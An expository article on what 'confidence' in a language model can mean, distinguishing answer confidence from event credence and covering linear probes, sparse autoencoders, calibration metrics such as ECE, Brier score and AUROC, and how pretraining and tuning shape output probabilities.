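# Answer confidence and event likelihood in language models: which one does a probe recover?

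## What do people mean by a language model's confidence or probability?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the network outputs probabilities, researchers speak of a model's "confidence" in an answer, or the "probability" it gives to an event, but these words can refer to several quantities. Anyone with access to the model can compute some of them, while others are hidden and may not exist in any simple form. Researchers who try to recover such quantities from the numbers inside the network have to say which one they mean.

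Suppose someone asks a model "Will this volcano erupt this year?" and the model answers "No". People could mean any of six quantities by the model's confidence or probability. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Quantity | Definition | Object | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The part of the next-token distribution that falls on the token "No" | A token | 0.93 |
| Entropy | How spread out the next-token distribution is; zero when all the mass is on one token | All possible next tokens | 0.45 bits |
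| Response probability, π | The probability that the model answers in the negative, in whatever words | An answer | 0.98 |
| Answer confidence | The probability, by the model's own lights, that "No" is correct | The correctness of an answer | 0.90 |
| Event credence, p | The probability, by the model's own lights, that the volcano erupts this year | An event in the world | 0.10 |
| Stated probability | The number the model writes when someone asks for one | Whatever the request was about | "5%" |

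The response probability differs from the token probability because one answer can be worded in many ways. For example, a model may put some probability on "heads" and some on "the coin landed on heads". *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning. The sums for all the rival answers make up the response distribution. However, it is not obvious which sum should include "probably heads".

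Answer confidence and event credence are the hidden quantities. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, whereas a model's output probabilities are assigned to tokens, as Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They find it plausible that language models have credences but judge the evidence inconclusive. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, define a credence for each possible answer as a reference standard, without assuming that the model has credences. They take the largest as the model's confidence on the question and test whether measured confidences are consistent with any coherent set of credences.

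When a language model states a probability, it may mean the probability that its answer is correct or the probability that an event will happen. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt shows a model its own earlier answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct, with ten classes from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A model that answered "No" when asked whether a volcano will erupt could choose "Almost certain" for that answer and, without contradicting itself, write "5%" when asked how likely an eruption is.

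Researchers also ask a model about its own correctness and read the token probabilities of its reply. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses two such measures. P(True) comes from asking the model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", comes from asking the model whether it knows the answer before it gives one. The paper treats each measure as a probability of being correct only after someone has recalibrated it on questions with known answers, even though both look like answer confidence.

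### From the residual stream to a next-token distribution

Most current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

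h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [attention output + MLP output], summed over layers 1 to ℓ

Here h(0) is the vector for the input token. Attention modules mostly move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. They change with every input, whereas the network's parameters stay fixed after training.

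After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For a token k with logit x(k),

P(k) = exp(x(k)/T) / Σ exp(x(i)/T), with the sum over all tokens i

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. T is the temperature, which the user sets. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, "No", "Nope", "Yes" and "Perhaps", with logits 5, 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.930, 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006. The first is the table's 0.93 for the token "No", and the first two add up to its 0.98 for a negative answer in either wording. At T = 2 the probability of "No" falls to about 0.69. Keeling and Street argue that a model's credences, if it has any, presumably lie in its parameters,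 so a number that changes with an outside setting is a poor guide to them. They suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice.

The entropy of the distribution is

H = −Σ P(i) log₂ P(i)

in bits, so that a fair coin has an entropy of 1. The four-token example comes to 0.45 bits at T = 1 and 1.34 bits at T = 2. Entropy usually rises as the top token's probability falls, but it can also change while that probability stays the same. If "No" has probability 0.9 and a single other token has the rest, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Spread that remaining tenth evenly over a thousand tokens and the entropy rises to 1.47 bits, though "No" is exactly as probable as before. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, therefore measure both. They also compute each measure twice at every step of a model's written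 reasoning, once for the next token and once for the final answer to which the reasoning leads. A model about to discuss the volcano might be torn between opening with "Based" and opening with "Given" while its eventual answer is hardly in doubt.

### Linear probes and sparse features

Researchers can compute token probabilities and entropy directly from a model's output. To measure what the output doesn't show, they examine the model's activations, most often with a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a linear classifier on the activations at each layer of a network to predict the correct label, without changing the network.

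With a language model the procedure runs as follows. A researcher passes many prompts through the model and saves the vector h at a chosen layer and token position. Each saved vector gets a label y. The researcher then looks for the weights W and offset b that make

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

as close as possible to the labels, where g is a softmax if the labels are categories and does nothing if they are numbers. Prompts that played no part in the fitting serve as the test.

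The label determines what the probe is rewarded for predicting. From the same saved vectors for a thousand questions about volcanoes, a researcher could fit:

- a correctness probe, with the label 1 wherever the model's answer turned out right;
- an event-probability probe, with the label 1 wherever the volcano erupted, or with a known probability of eruption as the label;
- a probe for entropy or for the stated probability, with those numbers as labels.

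The four probes need not find the same direction in the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used 3,000 trials on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to fit one probe to whether the model's answer was correct and another to the confidence the model stated, at every layer and at several token positions. *Not One Belief* (2026) credits Miao and Ungar with finding that a linear probe for accuracy and the direction behind stated confidence were nearly at right angles. The labels can also come from a different model. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) fitted probes to a small model's activations, using labels that record whether a much larger model's entropy was near zero.

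A probe can predict its label well without recovering the quantity the label stands for. It may instead detect a property that correlates with the label, such as the topic of the question. Good predictions also don't show that the model uses the information, which, as Barez and colleagues note, may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on the output. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe can miss what a nonlinear one would find. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) observed that researchers have taken good probing results as evidence of several different things, including the quality of a representation and how easily information can be extracted from it.

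Sparse autoencoders do without labels. Such an autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then to rebuild the vector from that list. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, the second term penalises the total size of the entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of z, together with the direction it contributes to the rebuilt vector, is a sparse feature. Its name comes afterwards, when researchers or automated tools look at the texts that activate it most and guess what they share. Suppose a feature is active on texts about improbable disasters. It might track low event credence, but it might equally track the word "unlikely" or the topic of disasters, and the autoencoder's training gives no reason to prefer one name to another.

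### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A language model's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, a model may spread its probability over several years when asked for the date of a minor treaty that appeared once or twice in its training text, and one sentence in the prompt could remove that uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, so it remains however much information the model has. The model's best estimate that the next roll of a fair die will be a six is one in six, even if its training covered dice thoroughly.

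A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty is behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is at 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. They also borrow an example in which a weather forecaster is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50% but has little faith in a different estimate, of 20%, because data are scarce. Similarly, an event credence of 0.10 for the volcano could be based on a long record of eruptions or on almost no evidence.

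The border between the two kinds is not fixed. Someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict its fall better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of analysis. For the volcano, the classification depends on whether the analysis allows for new instruments on its slopes.

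A language model's entropy also depends on how many ways a text can naturally continue. Ahdritz and colleagues contrast the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one right continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many natural ones. Even a model with complete information about the lake will have high entropy after the second prompt. That entropy is aleatoric even though no event in the world is uncertain.

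### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that forecast news events, defines three measures that recur in this research. Each uses a confidence c between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the fraction that proved correct:

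ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, summed over bins b

where n(b) is the number of predictions in the bin and N the total. Say a model gives five answers at 0.9 and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The first bin is off by 0.3 and the second by nothing, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

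Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A correct answer given 0.9 confidence has a Brier score of 0.01, and a wrong answer given 0.8 confidence has a score of 0.64, so the average is 0.325. Lower is better, as with ECE.

The third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), concerns ranking alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

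AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the score of the correct answer and c⁻ that of the wrong one. If the correct answers have scores 0.9 and 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.8 and 0.4, the correct answer wins three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75. A coin flip would give 0.5.

Because AUROC depends only on order, scores can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If two correct answers score 0.99 and 0.98 and two wrong ones score 0.97 and 0.96, the AUROC is 1, although the average confidence is 0.975 and only half the answers are right. Changing the scores to 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 does not change the AUROC but lowers the Brier score from 0.47 to 0.025. Scores can also be calibrated but useless for ranking. Matta and colleagues describe a predictor that always reports the model's overall accuracy, which is 0.5 in this example. Its calibration error is zero,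 but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

All three formulas work equally well when y records whether an event happened, so a score is meaningful only if we specify what y records. If the volcano doesn't erupt, an event credence of 0.10 gives a Brier penalty of 0.01. Mistaking that 0.10 for the model's confidence in its correct answer, "No", would give a penalty of 0.81.

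## When do answer confidence and event likelihood agree, and when do they differ?

Whether answer confidence equals event credence depends on the form of the question. For example, a well-informed model should give a credence of 1/6 to a fair die landing on six, but its answer confidence should be different for each of three questions about that event.

| Question | Answer | Credence in a six | Confidence in the answer |
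|---|---|---|---|
| Will the die land on six? | "No" | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Which number will the die land on? | "Six" | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| What is the probability of a six? | "1/6" | 1/6 | Nearly 1 |

In the second row the model has to pick some number, and six is as good as any other.

The arithmetic below assumes that a model's credences in rival outcomes add up to 1, but measured confidences often don't. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers from a model to each of 1,500 factual questions, asked the model for the probability that each answer was correct, and added up the probabilities for the distinct answers. The totals differed from 1 by about 5 on average. The formulas therefore describe how coherent credences relate to each other, and a model's reported confidences may not satisfy them.

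### Yes/no questions

If a model answers "Yes" when asked whether an event will happen, the answer is correct exactly when the event happens, so the confidence in it is p. If the model answers "No", the confidence is 1 − p. A model that gives the likelier answer therefore has

c = max(p, 1 − p) = 0.5 + |p − 0.5|

When a model gives the more likely answer to a yes/no question about an event, its confidence c is max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability it assigns to the event. Plotted against p, c forms a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5, where c is also 0.5. Events with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 both give c = 0.9, so confidence alone shows how far p is from 0.5 but not in which direction. The answer supplies the direction, because "No" with a confidence of 0.9 means p = 0.1 and "Yes" with a confidence of 0.9 means p = 0.9. If the model gives the less likely answer, its confidence is min(p, 1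 − p), which is below 0.5.

Forecasting benchmarks make the same conversion when they score accuracy. *WorldReasoner* (2026), for example, counts a forecast as "yes" if p is at least 0.5 and as "no" otherwise.

Psychologists have long used separate methods to ask people for the two quantities. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, illustrate both with the question of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In the half-range method, people choose the alternative they think is more likely, then state the probability that their choice is correct (c), which must be at least 0.5. In the full-range method, the experimenter fixes one alternative in advance and people state its probability (p), anywhere from 0 to 1. To work out how often people were right in a full-range task, Lichtenstein and colleagues convert p into an answer, so someone who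 gives rain a probability of 0.1 is counted as correct if the day stays dry.

Converting event likelihood into answer confidence can hide errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that most studies of weather forecasters found a bias in the same direction at every level of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 on 100 days and 0.7 on another 100, and it rains on 20 days of the first group and 60 of the second. Both forecasts are ten percentage points too high. The forecaster's answer is "no rain" for the first group, which is right on 80 days, and "rain" for the second, which is right on 60. Every answer has a confidence of 0.7, and 140 of the 200 answers (70%) are right, so the answer confidence is perfectly calibrated even though the event credence is not.

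Answer confidence c and event likelihood p have the same Brier score when each is scored against its own outcome. When the answer is "No", c is 1 − p and the record of correctness is 1 − y, where y records whether the event happened. The difference between forecast and outcome changes only in sign, which squaring removes. AUROC can differ, however. Suppose half of a set of events have a credence of 0.4 and half a credence of 0.6, and they happen at those rates. Then p has an AUROC of 0.60 for ranking which events will happen, while c has an AUROC of 0.5 for ranking which answers are right, because it is 0.6 for every question.

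### Base rates

If all the credences in a dataset fall on the same side of 0.5, the V reduces to a straight line. The correlation between c and p is then −1 if the credences are below 0.5, where c = 1 − p, and +1 if they are above it, where c = p. If the credences are spread symmetrically around 0.5, the correlation is zero, although c and p are still dependent, since p determines c. For each event at 0.5 + d there is another at 0.5 − d with the same c, so high confidence is as common for unlikely events as for likely ones.

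If a model's credences are all below 0.5, it answers "No" to every question, and each answer is correct exactly when the event doesn't happen. A correctness probe and an event-probability probe trained on outcomes then have the same labels with 0 and 1 swapped. Fitting them in the same way gives the same direction with opposite signs, so a researcher with only this dataset can't tell whether that direction represents answer confidence or event likelihood. A test that distinguishes them needs events with credences above 0.5 as well as below.

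Real forecasting questions mostly resolve "No". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) examined 200 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, most of them taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Only 12% resolved "Yes" (11% for Polymarket, 15% for Metaculus and 18% for Manifold). If a model's credences on such questions also average 12%, at most 24% of them can be 0.5 or higher, because a larger share would put the average above 12% even if all the other credences were 0. So c = 1 − p on at least 76% of the questions.

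A low base rate does not guarantee a correlation near −1 between answer confidence and event likelihood, because a few distant points can change a correlation a great deal. Nine events with credences of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.45 give a correlation of exactly −1, but adding one event with a credence of 0.95 changes it to −0.07. A low base rate is a reason to suspect that one quantity falls as the other rises, but determining how closely they follow this pattern requires the credences themselves or good estimates of them.

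A balanced dataset can have the same problem within its topics. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 1,531 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, of which 42.3% resolved "Yes". In the sample of 300 used for evaluation, 20.8% of the questions about elections and 60.0% of those about companies resolved "Yes". A model with credences near these rates would tend to be most confident about the least likely election events and the most likely company events. The overall correlation between confidence and likelihood could still be close to zero.

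Mixing easy and hard questions can also make the two quantities correlate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a dataset with 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who knows only these rates would have credences of 0.5 and 0.05 and confidences of 0.5 and 0.95, giving a correlation of −1. A probe that detected only the question type would predict both perfectly. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this. The forecaster would be right about 95% of the time on the rare events, but so would one who gave each of them a credence of 0.45, since both would always answer "No".

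### Open questions

To answer an open question, the model names an outcome instead of accepting or rejecting a fixed event. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 50,000 such questions generated from news articles. One is about who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model gives its best guess and the probability that it is correct. The answer "Yulia Svyrydenko" is correct exactly when she is confirmed by that date, so the model's confidence in the answer equals its credence in that event. In general, if q(a) is the credence in outcome a, the confidence in the answer a is also q(a).

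Their scoring rule relies on this. A model that states a probability s scores 1 − (s − 1)² if its answer is right and −s² if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is r, the expected score is

r × [1 − (s − 1)²] − (1 − r) × s² = 2rs − s²

The expected score is largest at s = r, where it equals r². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer with the highest chance of being correct and stating that chance accurately. For example, if three candidates A, B and C have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model states the true chance for whichever it chooses, their expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.

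Answer confidence and event likelihood are equal only for the event that the answer names. Suppose a model has credences q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in wins for candidates A, B and C. If it answers "A" when asked who will win, its confidence is 0.5, but its credence in a win for C is 0.2. If asked "Will C win?", it should answer "No" with a confidence of 0.8. The confidence changes because the question does, while the model's credences stay the same. The best answer to a yes-or-no question has a confidence of at least 0.5, but the best answer to an open question can have less, such as 0.1 when there are ten equally likely candidates.

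In a yes/no question, c and the answer together determine p, but with more than two possible outcomes, confidence in one answer doesn't determine the probability of each of the others. If a model gives candidate A a probability of 0.5, the other half could be divided in any way between B and C. On multiple-choice questions, *WorldReasoner* records only the chosen option and the confidence in it. When that option turns out wrong, the benchmark's logarithmic score treats all the remaining probability as the probability of the true outcome. If B won, a model that gave A 0.5 and B 0.3 would be scored as if it had given B 0.5.

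So far the answer has been fixed. Before the model answers, its chance of being correct also depends on its response distribution:

P(correct) = Σ π(a) q(a), summed over all answers a

Each term is the probability that the model gives an answer multiplied by the probability that the answer is right. (The formula assumes that the random draw that picks the answer has no connection with the outcome.) The same credences can go with very different response distributions:

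| How the model answers | π for A, B, C | Expected correctness | Largest π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the likeliest outcome | 1, 0, 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Samples from its credences | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 | 0.5 |

Expected correctness is a weighted average of the credences, so it can't exceed the largest credence. The model that always answers "A" reaches that limit, but its largest response probability is twice its chance of being right. For the model that samples, the largest response probability is the right confidence for the answer "A" but overstates the chance that its next answer will be correct.

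The measures P(True) and P(IK) differ in this way. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) defined P(True) for a specific answer, so it corresponds to q(a), and P(IK) for an answer that the model has yet to give, so it corresponds to the sum. They describe P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as really a question about the model.

Researchers estimate the true value of P(IK) by sampling. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) drew 20 answers to each trivia question and took the fraction that were correct. This fraction depends on which answer is right, so it estimates π for that answer and doesn't involve the model's credences. For the model that samples from its credences, the fraction would be near 0.5 if the right answer is A, 0.3 if it is B and 0.2 if it is C. Weighting these values by the credences gives 0.38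 again.

Whether the largest π can stand in for answer confidence therefore has to be tested. Matta and colleagues call the assumption that a model's response distribution equals its credences "sampling faithfulness". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested a consequence of this assumption on trivia and mathematics questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 responses to each question, merged those with the same meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, the two nearly always agreed when the model answered directly.

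Models further trained as assistants were often overconfident. Like the model that always answers "A", they repeated their answers more consistently than their accuracy justified. Base models that reasoned step by step about school mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, although its share of the responses was well below 100%. Even where the shares match the accuracy, they do so on average over many questions, which doesn't establish that π equals the model's credences on any one of them.

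### Questions that ask for a probability

If someone asks a model for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, the right answer is "0.5", and the model can be almost certain of it. Its confidence in that answer is then close to 1, while its credence in heads is 0.5. If someone instead asks whether the coin will land heads, the model can justify a confidence of only 0.5 in either answer.

The response distribution changes with the question too. Suppose a coin is known to land heads 70% of the time. A model that maximizes accuracy will always answer "heads" when asked for the outcome, so π is 1 for that answer while the answer confidence is 0.7. It should always answer "0.7" when asked for the probability, so π is again 1, but the answer confidence is now nearly 1 as well. Wagner and Abend point out that a model that aims only at accuracy still has reason to report its credence in this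 case, because that number is the accurate answer.

Questions about coins and dice with known chances separate the two quantities well, because the event's probability can be anything from 0 to 1 while confidence in the stated probability stays close to 1. Confidence can also vary while the event's probability stays the same. Suppose a coin is drawn from a bag that holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Before anyone looks at the coin, the credence in heads is 0.5, as it is for a fair coin. But if the question is what chance this particular coin has of landing heads, the answer is either 0 or 1, so "0.5" is certainly wrong. A model should give 0 and 1 a credence of 0.5 each.

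For most real-world events, it is harder to say what would make a stated probability correct. If a model gives a volcano a 5% chance of erupting this year, neither an eruption nor a quiet year would show that 5% was wrong. To measure the model's confidence in that number, a researcher has to choose a standard for it, such as the long-run eruption rate at similar volcanoes, and a margin of error, since an estimate will rarely match the standard exactly.

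An estimate of a number can become a statement that is true or false. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of the population of Brazil, which can become the statement that the population exceeds 85 million. In the same way, an estimate of how often volcanoes erupt can become the statement "similar volcanoes erupt in more than 3% of years". A model might have a credence of 0.9 in that statement and a credence of 0.05 in an eruption this year. If someone asks "How confident are you?" after the model has answered "5%", both 0.9 and 0.05 are reasonable replies.

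## Can the probability of an output be read as the probability of an event?

Researchers often take the probability that a model gives to an answer as the probability of the event that the answer describes. If a model puts 0.9 on "Yes" when asked whether a volcano will erupt, they conclude that it estimates a 90% chance of an eruption. Wagner and Abend argue in a position paper that this is usually a mistake, because people use language models for three different tasks and a perfect model would have different output probabilities for each. Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time, although people write "heads" in 75% of their sentences about it.

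| Task | Prompt | What a perfect model does |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the distribution of text | "The coin landed on" | Continues with "heads" 75% of the time |
| Predict the best response | "Which side will the coin land on?" | Answers "heads" every time |
| Report the event's probability | "What is the probability of heads?" | Answers "0.6" every time |

Only the last row contains the coin's true probability. There, the model states it in its output, and it gives that output with probability 1. There is no reason for the model in the second row to answer "heads" 60% of the time, because that would lower its accuracy from 60% to 52%. Wagner and Abend call the last task second-order prediction and consider it the sound way to get event probabilities from a language model, unless someone trains a separate estimator. An event-probability probe is meant to be such an estimator.

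### How text about events departs from the events

Wagner and Abend treat a text as written by someone who has beliefs and follows some rule for putting them into words. They consider three cases.

In the first case, a single outcome has several wordings, and how common each one is depends on how people write, not on the coin. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings helps only if a program can recognise them all. This is harder with models trained to follow instructions, because they often open with "Certainly" or "Sure". Their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly, according to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

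In the second case, the writer has seen the outcome. If writers truthfully reported every toss, 60% of the reports would be of heads, and a perfect model of that text would give "heads" a probability of 0.6. But people mention some outcomes more readily than others, which is known as reporting bias. Suppose the coin lands heads 600 times and tails 400 times, and people report half of the heads but only a quarter of the tails. The text then contains 300 reports of heads and 100 of tails, which gives the 75% above. Wagner and Abend cite Paik and colleagues (2021), who showed that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

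In the third case, the writer hasn't seen the outcome and has to predict it. The probability of "heads" in the text is then

P("heads") = Σ P(f) × P(f yields "heads"), summed over the rules f that writers might follow

The output probability of "heads" equals the coin's probability of heads, 0.6, if the writers estimate that probability correctly and report it faithfully, which here means saying "heads" with a probability equal to their estimate. If half of the writers do so and half always name the likelier side, the output probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. If they all wrongly believe that the coin is fair and choose at random, it is 0.5. It can also be 0.6 by coincidence, for example if 60% of writers always say "heads" and 40% always say "tails", whatever they believe. Wagner and Abend expect both conditions to fail in practice. Faithful reporting is especially unlikely, because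 a writer who wants to be right should always say "heads".

The share of people who hold an opinion is also a poor guide to the probability that it is true. Wagner and Abend use a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced these shares would output that claim in about one conversation out of ten, but the evidence doesn't make the claim 10% likely. The share can also be lower than the probability. If 101 judges answer a yes/no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, although typically only about 60% of the judges agree with it.

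### What each stage of training optimises

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. The training minimises the cross-entropy between the text and the model's output, which for a choice between a few answers is

−Σ p(a) log₂ π(a), summed over all answers a

where p(a) is how often the text gives answer a and π(a) is how often the model does. The minimum is at π = p. If 60% of reports say "heads", a model that gives "heads" 0.6 has a loss of 0.97 bits, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 1.42 bits. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching the text, including its reporting bias.

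Instruction tuning usually keeps the same loss but changes the training text to example responses that people selected or wrote because they were helpful. If the examples include good predictions about the coin, those predictions are all "heads", and the model learns to always answer "heads".

Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. It gives a reward to each individual output, so the highest average reward comes from always producing the best one. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the result as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution. If r(a) is the expected reward for answer a, π₀ is the starting distribution and β is the strength of the penalty (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀), the best distribution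 is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.6 for "heads" and gets a reward of 1 for each correct call. The expected rewards are 0.6 for "heads" and 0.4 for "tails". The probability of "heads" rises to 0.92 with β = 0.1 and to 0.99 with β = 0.05, even though the coin and the model's information about it have not changed.

Scoring rules can add to this effect. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, citing Kalai and colleagues.

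Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how concentrated a tuned model's outputs can become. They told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two numbers, it switched to B. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30, although it could do this by restating the prompt. A harder test used 100 opinion-survey questions whose results were not in the prompt. Error was measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average error was 0.22 when the model described the spread of answers and 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated respondents.

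They also followed one model family, OLMo-2, through its training. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training alone doesn't seem to cause the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining had an error of 0.17, against 0.20 for the original and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. There were exceptions, such as a 70/30 choice on which the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B came closer to the target than its base model did.

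These results support Wagner and Abend's view that a tuned model's output probabilities are a poor guide to event probabilities, but the pursuit of accuracy can't fully explain them. The prompts asked for random draws, so a model that always gave the more likely option wasn't following the instruction.

### The case for output probabilities

One argument for reading output probabilities as event probabilities is that faithful reports reflect how often events occur, and pretraining is well suited to learning those frequencies. Calibration results also support this reading. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that pretrained models' probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions were often well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same for base models' direct answers to open questions. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the more accurate base models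 were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues also propose an explanation. Suppose that, on some group of questions, a model's most common answer takes up 70% of its response distribution but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that share to 60%, across all wordings of the answer, would reduce the cross-entropy by about 0.03 bits per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining removes any error the network can easily learn to correct.

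To make the correction, the network has to adjust its first token according to how its answer is likely to turn out. In theory, then, a model should be well calibrated when it can predict its own response distribution from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on school mathematics by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to make that prediction. The models were better calibrated in the settings where the add-ons predicted well. On this account, step-by-step reasoning weakens calibration because a model usually can't predict its final answer before reasoning.

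Calibration also depended on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and an instruction-tuned version, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version that had also been preference-tuned. Wagner and Abend consider overconfidence in tuned models an expected result of training for the best response.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on trivia, other factual questions and mathematics, all of which have settled answers. Text usually answers such questions correctly, so the spread in a base model's answers mostly reflects missing knowledge, and its output probabilities can also serve as answer confidence. This resembles Wagner and Abend's second case, in which writers know the outcome and report it faithfully. Text written before an election or an eruption,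 however, can contain only predictions of the outcome. Good calibration on trivia doesn't show that writers predict an outcome as often as it happens. Nakkiran and colleagues make a related exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Their theory doesn't predict calibration there because the questions are unlike most of the pretraining text.

It is also unclear whether stated probabilities are better in practice. Wagner and Abend concede that they are often poorly calibrated, but attribute this to the models' limited knowledge and reasoning, which better training could improve. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions about stated and token probabilities, and shows that which does better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same. In classification tasks, *Evaluation Pitfalls and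 Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence performed worse under proper evaluation, while token probabilities held steady. On hard factual questions, Matta and colleagues found that the share of sampled answers that agreed was the best measure for ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.83. Stated confidence and the token probability of "True" both scored below 0.60.

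A model's token probabilities can be combined with the probability it states. If a model writes "95%", its token probabilities also show how likely it was to write other digits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations* proposes averaging over the possible digits, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The first digit contributes 86 and the second 3.5, so the average is 89.5%. This calculation treats the digits as independent, which they are not. The token probabilities describe which number the model will write, and only the number refers to the event or answer.

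### Do any of these measures track credences?

A calibrated probability need not be a credence, which is supposed to be a state of the model that helps explain its behavior. Keeling and Street examine three ways of measuring credences and argue that each could fail even if models have credences.

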